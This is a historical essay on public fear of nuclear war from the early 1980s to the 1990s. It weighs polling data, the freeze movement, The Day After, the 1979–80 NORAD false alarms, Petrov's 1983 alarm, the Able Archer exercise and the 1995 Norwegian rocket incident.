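On 12 June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York for a nuclear freeze and disarmament. Powell calls it the largest political demonstration in the nation's history. That November, voters in eight states approved freeze proposals. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October.

The size of the campaign is a poor guide to how much opinion had changed. Fiske reports that support for a measure like the mutual freeze had held firm since 1945. In this period 77% supported a mutual freeze, though most people did not support a freeze by the United States alone. Organisers had now given people something to march and vote for.

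Most supporters of a freeze did not identify with the movement either. In November 1982, Reagan argued on television for the MX, a large new missile. In a poll for Time soon afterward, only 32% saw the freeze campaign as a genuine grass-roots drive, while 54% thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before. The share who thought the country already had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself had dropped from 71% in October to 59%, although support for the MX was falling.

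Researchers disagree about how far leaders and campaigners shape public feeling about nuclear war. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 American surveys and concluded that public attitudes change in response to real events reported by the media. He found no evidence that beliefs spread from politicians and experts to the public. The gradual rise in students' worry fits his conclusion better than it fits the idea that the freeze campaign created the alarm. But Graham mainly studied attitudes to arms control, and campaigners may have more influence over how often people think about nuclear war than over which policies they support.

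### Missiles and protest in Europe

In October 1983, weeks before the first new missiles were due, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn, London, Rome and The Hague. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva the next day.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) reports survey results that bear on whether people in these countries thought war especially likely. Gallup's partners in many countries asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from zero to ten. The table shows the share who chose five or more.

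| Country | Due to receive the missiles | 1981–84 average | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 55% | 49% |
| Spain | No | 49% | 22% |
| France | No | 42% | 24% |
| Belgium | Yes | 34% | 24% |
| West Germany | Yes | 34% | 18% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 33% | 14% |
| Britain | Yes | 32% | 20% |
| Italy | Yes | 28% | 22% |

Expectation of world war was lower in all five countries that were to receive the missiles than in Spain or France, and France had only a small peace movement. People seem to have protested where they might stop a pending government decision, rather than where they thought war most likely. Slemrod warns that "world war" may have meant different things in different languages, so small gaps between countries are weak evidence. The gap between the Netherlands and the United States is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

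Expectation then fell much further in Western Europe than in the United States. Part of the fall may come from Slemrod's calculations, because the earlier figures leave out people with no opinion and the later ones may include them. But that would explain the whole fall in West Germany only if nearly half of West Germans had no opinion in 1986. Eurobarometer's *Public Opinion in the European Community* (1988) also charts growing confidence in world peace between 1980 and 1988.

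Flynn and Rattinger's *The Public and Atlantic Defense*, a review of polls from seven Western countries, found that national security became more important to people in the early 1980s but still mattered much less than economic problems. Europeans distrusted the Soviet Union, but few saw an immediate Soviet threat. Many thought the build-up of weapons on both sides was itself the danger.

In Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, people gave nuclear issues more importance as the main left-wing parties turned against the missiles. Flynn and Rattinger suspect that some people called the issue important because everyone around them did. This differs from Graham's finding in the United States, though the European parties were arguing over missiles that would soon arrive in their own countries. In the 1983 elections, the issue had little effect on the result in West Germany. In Britain it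 contributed heavily to the defeat of the Labour Party, which had promised to give up nuclear weapons, so many voters who cared about the issue evidently wanted to keep them.

### Fewer people expected to survive

About 40% of Americans in the 1950s rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and 70% did by 1983. Lyons reports in *Facing Fear in America* that the share had already reached 52% a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought the armed forces would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Fiske, drawing on a 1983 review of the polls by Kramer, Kalick and Milburn, suggests that people lost this confidence because they thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited.

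The growth of the Soviet arsenal, from about 25 weapons in 1951 to about 25,000 in 1978, gave them a better reason. Public opinion about how severe a war would be therefore moved in the right direction, even if many people misjudged who was ahead. People's answers also depended on the kind of war they imagined. In March 1982, Newsweek's pollsters described a limited Soviet attack on some American military bases, and 51% rated their chances as poor, while 38% rated them as even.

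Powell cites *Los Angeles Times* polls in which 53% of respondents said in March 1982 that they would rather die in an all-out nuclear war than live through it, and 63% said so in November 1985. Between the two polls, in October 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan published the theory of nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine that reached tens of millions of readers. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war would block most sunlight, and that temperatures on land would drop to about −25°C, killing crops and farm animals. Other scientists later predicted milder cooling that could still ruin harvests. The theory may have contributed to the increase, but most people expected the aftermath to be unbearable before they heard of it.

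### Concern and despair among the young

In the high school surveys, worry about nuclear war rose much more than the expectation of annihilation. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war more than quadrupled, while the share who agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes rose from 23% to 35%. Among girls, agreement rose from 20% to 36%.

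*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* separates two attitudes that researchers had often lumped together as "nuclear anxiety". Students high in concern often worried about nuclear war. Students high in despair thought annihilation likely and doubted that the human race would survive. The two attitudes were barely correlated. Concerned students tended to be interested in government, to believe they could influence it, and to oppose unilateral U.S. disarmament. Despairing students tended to have low self-esteem, poor mental health and little trust in politics.

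These links do not show that fear of the bomb made anyone depressed, because students who were already unhappy may have given gloomier answers about the world in general. But they help to explain who protested. People who worry and think that action can help have more reason to join a march than people who have given up on politics. A survey of over a thousand students in Toronto, which Beardslee describes, is consistent with this, since the most fearful students felt more able to influence politics than the rest.

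Using the same series of surveys, Diamond and Bachman conclude in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* that young people on the whole did not become fatalistic, but tended to treat nuclear war as a problem that was not imminent. This is compatible with the growing share who expected annihilation, since an eighteen-year-old could expect it within their lifetime and still think it was decades away.

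Other studies found levels of concern ranging from modest to near dread, depending partly on how the researchers asked. When 356 teenagers in the Chicago area answered a general question about the world's problems, only a fifth brought up nuclear war or nuclear energy. When 913 students in California rated a list of twenty possible worries in May 1983, 58% said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war, which ranked third, after the death of a parent and bad grades.

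In the large national survey, students who did not plan to go to college were gloomier than those who did, and 46% of black students expected annihilation, compared with 34% of white students. These findings contradict the psychiatrist Robert Coles, who argued from his own interviews that deep concern was mostly confined to the children of well-off antinuclear activists.

Teenagers elsewhere could be more worried than Americans while expecting war less. More than half of the California students thought a nuclear war would happen in their lifetimes. In a Swedish survey of 917 teenagers, only 26% did, but nuclear war was their top worry, and 42% called it their greatest. In Finland, 81% of 6,851 young people listed war among their three main fears. The samples and languages differed, so the exact gaps are not very meaningful, but great worry about war clearly doesn't mean people think it is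 likely.

### What Soviet citizens thought

For decades nobody polled Soviet citizens about foreign policy, so there is no Soviet series to compare with Gallup's. According to *The End of the Consensus That Never Was*, which describes some of the first such research, the authorities assumed that people silently and almost unanimously agreed with the government.

In a 1983 study summarised by Beardslee, the American doctor Eric Chivian and Soviet colleagues gave questionnaires to 293 Soviet children at two summer camps. Nuclear war was the children's greatest worry, and almost 90% found the prospect disturbing or very disturbing. 75% were hopeful that people could prevent it, compared with 25% of American students, but the Soviet children were more pessimistic than the Americans about surviving one.

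One of the camps was for children chosen for their achievements, and nearly all the children had taken part in official peace education. Some may have been repeating their teachers' lessons that nuclear war would be terrible and that the Soviet Union was working to prevent it. The study provides little evidence about what their parents feared.

### The autumn of 1983

Historians usually place the greatest danger of these years in the last months of 1983, because of a Soviet false alarm in September and NATO's Able Archer exercise in November. The public was already alarmed by then. The students' worry had quadrupled by the spring of 1982, the New York march took place that June, and the state freeze votes followed that November.

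Powell goes further and argues that expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982. In the polls he collected, an average of 40% of respondents thought nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982, and about 39% did in 1983. That difference is far too small to identify a peak, especially because Powell pooled questions about "the next few years" with others about whether war would ever come. The averages do show no great jump in 1983, and Powell finds no sign of one in the last months of that year either.

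Public worry rose during 1983. Time's pollsters repeatedly asked people whether the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot, a little or not at all. The share who said "a lot" was 51% in June, 59% in a poll that ended on 22 September, and 60% in early December. With samples of about a thousand, the usual size for such polls, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of eight points.

The most likely cause was the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner on 1 September, after it strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board were killed. The September poll ended four days before the false alarm, and by December the public still did not know about that alarm or the reaction to Able Archer in Moscow, so people were responding to the dangerous events they knew about. Their worry then faded slowly, and in November 1985 nearly eight in ten still worried at least a little.

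Accidental war was a familiar idea to the public. *WarGames*, a popular film released in June 1983, is about a teenager who breaks into an American air defence computer and starts a simulation that officers mistake for a Soviet attack. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports that half of the 10,720 high school students surveyed in New Jersey felt anxious about an accidental war, although only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States.

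### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. Estimates of its audience range from more than 80 million to more than 100 million. ABC and antinuclear groups had handed out hundreds of thousands of viewing guides, and campaigners advertised a telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR, for viewers who wanted to do something.

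The advance notice gave researchers time to prepare. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. Other news had little time to affect the answers, but the survey could not detect changes that took days of conversation to develop. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and questioned the same people again afterwards. They could measure slower changes, but other events could also have influenced the answers. Other studies used local samples or students, and some followed people for months.

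The studies had different weaknesses, so their agreement about policy is impressive. Fiske lists more than a dozen that looked for changes in people's views on nuclear policy, and none found any. Viewers did not change their minds about arms control, defence spending or the chance of war, and they trusted their leaders as much as before.

The evidence on feelings is less consistent. Some viewers, particularly those with less education, said they were more worried, and their worry lasted for at least a couple of weeks. Both viewers and non-viewers became more hopeless about nuclear war. But the share of Americans who worried a lot was almost the same in December as in September. The film may have made people who already worried a lot worry more, which the poll could not have detected.

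The film most clearly affected how much people thought about nuclear war. In a poll on 8 December, 18% named nuclear war or a related issue as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year, while 52% named economic problems. The increase can't be attributed to the film alone, because new missiles were arriving in Europe and the Geneva talks had just collapsed. The White House and Congress did not receive a surge of letters. People did contact antinuclear groups, but mostly to ask for information.

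Fiske's explanation is that thinking more about an issue tends to strengthen the feelings people already have about it. Most Americans already favoured a mutual freeze, and the film did not discuss policy or tell viewers what they could do. A 1970 study of a documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had similarly found more anxiety afterwards but no change in policy views. *Threads*, a British film shown on the BBC in September 1984, is bleaker still, following the survivors of an attack on Sheffield for more than a decade. It attracted far less research.

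Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did. He wrote in his diary, as quoted by Mental Floss, that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He could not say whether it would help the "anti-nukes", but he concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Powell thinks the film began to change Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons. The diary entry shows that the film upset him, but he already believed the conclusion he drew from it.

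## 1979–1983: False alarms and the Able Archer exercise

While public alarm was growing, the warning systems of both superpowers gave false warnings of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without President Carter on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Satellites and radars detected no launches, and after about eight minutes NORAD's officers concluded that the warning was false.

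According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Reporters heard a more reassuring explanation, that someone had loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake.

The story was in the newspapers within two days. On 14 November Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's leaders about the warning. The Carter administration sent a stiff reply, over the objections of Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser. Shulman wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held about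 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about missile signals, and fewer than 100 of them concerned a possible threat to North America.

False alarms also mattered more because the Pentagon had recently added a "launch-under-attack" option to its war plan. This option would let a president fire land-based missiles based on electronic warnings, before Soviet warheads could destroy them. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Colonel William Odom of the White House staff argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" for this and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

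Odom had received a false alarm himself. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how the Pentagon once called to tell him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He said the call had made him wonder how to use his last four or five minutes.

### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. Each message included the number of incoming missiles, which was normally 000. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began to fail and put a 2 in place of some of the zeros.

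On 28 May, thousands of nonexistent missiles briefly appeared on screens at two command centres, and officers took no action. In the early hours of 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The flying command post in the Pacific took off, for reasons nobody has explained, while the president's aircraft near Washington taxied into position and waited.

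The satellites and radars again showed nothing, and NORAD told the others so within minutes. The officers had good evidence that there was no attack, but they kept working through their procedures. About a quarter of an hour after the first warning, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference, and ten minutes later he raised it to a more serious level, meant for assessing real threats. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false number appeared.

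NORAD then ran the same computers to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred on 6 June, three days after the earlier false alarm had shown that the system could report nonexistent missiles. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that some SAC crews started their engines again.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that some other malfunction might one day cause another false alert, but he saw no chance of an irreversible mistake because people would check what the computers reported. The Stanford professor Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens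 and respond with an alert of their own. A defence official could only say he hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom soon called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

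Gates blamed exercise tapes for the alarm, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to Brzezinski to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which seems more likely. The June alarm came in the middle of the night, Odom had listened to the Pentagon's conference call and found it "eerie", and SAC's screens showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. The date affects how far officials misled the public. In November 1979 they told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to tell top officials about, which may have been true if the call to Brzezinski came in June 1980.

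### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, a siren sounded at a command post near Moscow. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on a screen. New Soviet warning satellites indicated that Minuteman missiles were on their way from the United States, according to UPI (2019).

USA Today's *Cuban Missile Crisis, a misplaced tape* (2022) puts the number at five or more. Petrov's training led him to expect a far larger American attack, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

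Petrov's job was to report on the warning, and other people would have had to believe it and order an attack. A congressman quoted by USA Today thought Soviet leaders would probably have launched a massive strike if Petrov had followed protocol. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement at once. Miles argues that officers who seriously expected an American attack would have questioned it.

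This is a good argument, but the officers may simply have distrusted a system that was only about a year old. Miles himself notes that Soviet policymakers had limited confidence in their own technology. It was also lucky that the system showed so few missiles. If Petrov had seen 1,400, as NORAD's officers did in 1979, he would have lost his main reason for doubt. The satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning, so anyone less sure than Petrov would have had little time to check whether the alarm was real.

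Soviet newspapers did not report the alarm, and no one leaked it to Western ones. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described it in a Russian military history journal in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the 1983 scenario, fighting in the Middle East spreads, and Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November they enter West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO fires nuclear weapons at Eastern European cities and, when this fails to stop the advance, launches an all-out attack.

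According to a British intelligence report from March 1984, republished by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for using nuclear weapons in the 1983 exercise. In earlier years, the imaginary forces began at the highest level of alert. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved them there in stages from normal readiness, as would happen before a real war.

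Some popular accounts make Able Archer sound more alarming than it was. *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) includes an airlift of 19,000 American troops in the exercise, but the airlift was part of Reforger, a separate exercise earlier that autumn. The White House kept President Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs out of Able Archer to show that it was only practice.

The fullest account of the Soviet reaction is Leonard Perroots's *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a memo he wrote as he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1983 he was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. American eavesdroppers had learned that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes, which meant at least 108 aircraft if every regiment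 obeyed.

One squadron asked to leave the jamming equipment off its aircraft because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron's crews were loading weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested that the weapons were live. The Soviet air force also secretly stopped routine flights, and American intelligence took about a week to raise even one warning indicator.

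General Billy Minter, who commanded the American air forces in Europe, asked Perroots whether to raise his forces' readiness. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was too little evidence to justify an alert. A month later Perroots saw a second report that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert and that this "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

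That admission complicates the story that Perroots saw through the crisis and prevented a war. He made the right decision partly because he did not know how serious the alert was. He later learned that KGB analysts expected a Western attack to begin from the alert level that NATO was simulating. If American aircraft had really gone on alert, Soviet officers might have taken it as the sign of an attack they were waiting for. Two CIA officials who reviewed the memo agreed that another officer might have recommended an alert and that the consequences could have been serious.

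### What the spies reported

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made early warning of an attack a priority for Soviet intelligence. The resulting project, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), was supposed to combine reports from many countries to detect preparations for a Western first strike. Agents were to watch for full car parks at government offices, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. According to the National Security Archive, some features of Able Archer matched the signs Soviet intelligence was looking for in Britain.

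Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, told his handlers about growing paranoia in Moscow. He later recalled an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November, which reported an alert at American bases as a possible step towards a nuclear strike. No historian has found the telegram. Gordievsky did not believe in the threat himself, and Perroots stresses that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert of the Soviet air force. His story and the American intercepts are therefore separate evidence that something unusual was happening, but neither shows what Soviet leaders thought.

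East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported that he saw no preparations for war. Soviet listeners also monitored the circuits on which NATO would order a nuclear attack, and officers later said they would have recognised a real order. The new message formats might have made a real order harder to recognise.

Gordievsky's reports may have affected Reagan more than they affected anyone in Moscow. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them, and in January he gave a much more conciliatory speech. Kaplan attributes this change to the war scare. But Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that the president had long planned to build up American strength before negotiating. McFarlane also said Reagan thought the Soviet fear was either irrational or faked,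 though the diary suggests he took it more seriously.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

American intelligence agencies at first did not believe that Soviet leaders had expected NATO to attack. In May 1984 they advised Reagan that the Soviet war talk was propaganda, aimed mainly at discrediting American policy. They reasoned that the Soviets would have alerted far more than selected air units if they had expected an attack.

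Perroots's memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, to take a second look. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews for its secret review, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). It concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike, and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

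The board accepted that the analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation. Its best criticism was that they should also have asked what would happen if they were wrong. Mistaking propaganda for real fear would have done little harm, but dismissing real fear might have led the United States to frighten a government that was preparing to strike first.

The review's weakness is that its interviews were all with American and British officials, who could describe what Soviet forces did but had to infer why. Miles instead uses archives in former Warsaw Pact countries and Soviet officials' memoirs and interviews about the period. An East German military report written before the exercise described its script accurately and added that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak report on Able Archer is barely a page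 long.

The Soviet leadership does not seem to have been alarmed either. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill, so he might have discussed the danger privately with advisers. But his security staff recalled no emergency visits, and several of the people he would have consulted have since denied that there was a scare. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered "great tension" in 1983 but said nobody expected an immediate attack.

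RYaN was also much less advanced than Gordievsky's story suggests. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made, and the agencies did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Soviet leaders are therefore unlikely to have started a war on the basis of RYaN. They may still have been afraid, since the project existed because they worried about a surprise attack.

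Miles explains the alerts as a routine response to a large NATO exercise and extra caution around the 7 November holiday. He adds that they ended on 9 November, just as the exercise scenario reached nuclear war, when anyone who feared a disguised attack would have wanted the most protection. But the air force alert began five days before the holiday, and it was not routine. State Department historians wrote in the *Editorial Note* accompanying Perroots's memo that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, but they thought its reasons remained unclear.

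In the memo, which the State Department published in February 2021, Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close war had come, or whether it had been possible at all. Some journalists nevertheless thought the memo was conclusive. Jones and Hoffman (2021) reported in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* that fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood ready with nuclear bombs on board. Kaplan went further and wrote that top Soviet leaders had thought the attack was real. The memo does not fully support either statement. Perroots's analysts inferred live weapons in East Germany from a problem with one squadron's balance, and the phrase about nuclear weapons comes from the report on Poland.

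Miles replied in War on the Rocks that evidence of what Soviet leaders perceived has to come from the Eastern bloc. He is right about the leaders, but the American intercepts are good evidence of what Soviet units were doing, and those units could have been dangerous even if the Politburo was calm. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo to approve a pre-emptive strike, so one frightened commander probably would not have been enough to start a war. A war might have begun with a crash, a mistaken shot or an American alert, followed by a report to Moscow that NATO was attacking.

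### Missing files

More documents might settle the question, but many are closed or destroyed. The Soviet military and KGB files from November 1983 are still secret. The East German secret police shredded many of their papers in 1989 and spared some that made their agents look competent or peace-loving, so the surviving files are not a fair sample. The open archives show no sign of fear, which is strong evidence against a panic across the whole alliance but much weaker evidence about what a few generals in Moscow discussed.

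Some sources do suggest fear inside the Soviet military. In February 1984, a confidential article in the General Staff's journal said that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for real aggression. The National Security Archive, which published a translated extract, treats this as a sign of genuine alarm, but officers who wanted a larger budget would have had reason to write the same thing. According to a CIA paper that the Archive obtained, the agency did not know how much of the war scare was real and how much Soviet officials had created or used for their own ends.

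The American evidence has become harder to access. The 1990 review came out only in October 2015, after the National Security Archive had sought it for twelve years. The State Department withdrew the volume containing Perroots's memo from its website in 2022. It restored the volume in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer, according to Jones's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. The department cited court rulings that had let the CIA withhold the original memo. Copies of the deleted pages are still easy to find, so historians have lost little evidence so far. But the deletion makes the agencies less likely to release more soon.

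### How much danger was hidden?

The public learned about most of the American alarms almost at once and about the Soviet events years later.

| Event | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD alarm, November 1979 | Newspapers | 2 days |
| NORAD alarm, 28 May 1980 | Declassified memo, 2012 | 32 years |
| NORAD alarms, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Press reports | Days |
| Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Votintsev's article, 1993 | 10 years |
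| Reported Soviet fear during Able Archer | Book based on Gordievsky's story, 1988 | 5 years |
| Soviet preparations to use nuclear weapons | State Department history, 2021 | 37 years |

The public had some evidence in 1983 that Soviet leaders feared a nuclear attack. Soviet officials were publicly accusing Reagan of planning a nuclear war, and a week after Able Archer their defence minister warned in a newspaper that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for an attack. But the same officials were trying to stop NATO's new missiles, so Western readers had good reason to suspect propaganda. The CIA had far more information and also could not tell whether the fear was real.

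The more dangerous Petrov's alarm was compared with the American ones, the more secrecy distorted the public's view of the risk. Suppose that each of the three alarms the public knew about, in November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, had a one in a thousand chance of leading to nuclear war. If Petrov's was equally dangerous, the four together carried a risk of about 0.4%, and the public was unaware of a quarter of it. But a false alarm is more dangerous when relations are bad. If Petrov's was ten times as dangerous as each of the others, the total risk was about 1.3%, and the public was unaware of more than three quarters of it.

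The General Staff readily accepted Petrov's report, which points towards the lower figure. Able Archer would add to either total, but nobody can say by how much. The most likely route to war was an American alert in response to the Soviet one, and Perroots had advised against that before he knew how serious the Soviet alert was.

Despite the secrecy, people did not necessarily underestimate the overall danger. Even the higher total averages less than 0.3% a year from 1979 to 1983. The Pittsburgh respondents of the early 1980s knew nothing of Petrov's alarm, yet the odds they gave imply about a 1% chance a year of nuclear war from all causes.

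## 1985–2021: Fear fades after the Cold War

The share of American high school seniors who said they worried often or sometimes about the chance of nuclear war fell from 69% in spring 1986 to 20% in 1995. These figures come from the same yearly survey that had recorded the rise in worry since 1976. Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* gives them for every year from 1984 to 1996.

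Between 1986 and 1991, the share of students who worried about pollution rose from 44% to 72%, so the drop in worry about nuclear war was not simply part of a general drop in worry. The survey asked about each problem separately, so students did not have to leave out nuclear war to name newer problems.

The table compares the students' worry with the number of nuclear warheads in the world, as estimated in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

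| Year | Students who worried often or sometimes | Warheads worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 69% | 70,000 |
| 1987 | 58% | 68,000 |
| 1989 | 52% | 63,000 |
| 1991 | 42% | 54,000 |
| 1993 | 29% | 45,000 |
| 1995 | 20% | 40,000 |

Fear fell before arsenals did. The largest one-year drop in worry, 11 points, came between 1986 and 1987, when the stockpile shrank by only 3%. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at a summit in Iceland in October 1986, but they did not sign their first treaty to destroy missiles until December 1987. Adults' expectation of a world war also fell by almost half between 1983 and 1989, although the world had slightly more warheads in 1989 than in 1983.

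This order makes sense if people were judging how likely a war was. Better relations immediately made war less likely, while the treaties that followed mainly reduced the harm one could do.

Fear could also return quickly. Belgians' expectation of a world war dropped sharply between 1987 and 1989, then rose almost to its early-1980s level in November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. American students' worry kept falling through the Gulf War, perhaps because their survey asked about nuclear war rather than world war.

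The Soviet collapse brought new dangers. During the failed coup of August 1991, according to Lewis and Aghlani, the plotters took the nuclear briefcase Gorbachev would have used to authorise a launch and held it for three days. They already had the other two briefcases. Yet fewer students worried about nuclear war the following spring than before the coup.

### New fears in the polls

From 1993, the University of New Mexico and Sandia asked Americans every two years how the Soviet breakup had affected nuclear risks. *Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments* reports the results up to 2003. On a scale from 1 (greatly decreased) to 7 (greatly increased), the average answer about the chance of the United States being in a nuclear war was 3.9 in 1993 and 4.1 in 2003, so people thought, on average, that the breakup had made almost no difference. They rated the threat of nuclear terrorism at about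 7 out of 10 throughout.

These answers can be consistent with the fall in students' worry, because the question was about the breakup of the Soviet Union, which came after relations had already improved. Someone could think the end of the Cold War had made the world safer and still worry that the breakup would scatter Soviet weapons. The share of Americans who told Gallup that their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years also fell, from 48% in 1982 to 28% in 1991.

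Americans also rated China's nuclear weapons as a greater threat than Russia's in every survey from 1997 on. In 2003, 42% rated China's threat at 7 or more out of 10, compared with 21% for Russia's. CNDP estimated that Russia had 25,000 warheads in 1996 and China had 400. People were evidently judging intentions more than arsenals. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk of a deliberate attack, but a false alarm in Russia could have set off a far larger attack than any from China.

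India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Moore reports that in June, 37% of Americans thought the United States was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, and most expected other countries to use nuclear weapons against each other in that time. Pakistan's weapons were a serious threat to world peace according to 66%, and 47% said the same of India's. More than 80% saw a serious threat from Iraq and from Iran, which had no nuclear weapons.

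Moore concludes that the tests had little effect on opinion, but the evidence for this is weak because the previous poll was from 1991. The nine-point rise since then is too large to be due to chance, and without a poll from the spring of 1998, nobody can tell how much of it came from the tests.

Public attitudes toward nuclear terrorism followed the earlier pattern of high expectation and little worry. Pew Research Center's *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism* (1996) reported that 72% of respondents saw a chance that terrorists would attack an American city with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but only 13% worried about it a great deal. Senator Richard Lugar had just made the issue central to his presidential campaign and lost. The two survey answers are fairly easy to reconcile, because people who see a chance of an attack may not think it likely.

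Many teenagers again thought nuclear war was likely in early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. In *Teen Views on War, Military Service*, Lyons (2003) reports that 19% of 13- to 17-year-olds thought nuclear war very likely and 47% somewhat likely. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons, but the American government had been warning that it might soon get them.

### The Norwegian rocket

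On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia by letter in advance. Either the letter was lost in Moscow, or officials registered it without noticing that this rocket was much larger than the hundreds previously launched from the site. On Russian radar, the rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Frontline's *A close call* notes that a Trident fired from that area could reach Russia in ten minutes. Russian officers had also considered that an American attack might begin with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars.

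Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said publicly a day later that the alert had made him turn to his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) show that experts still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger at three out of ten.

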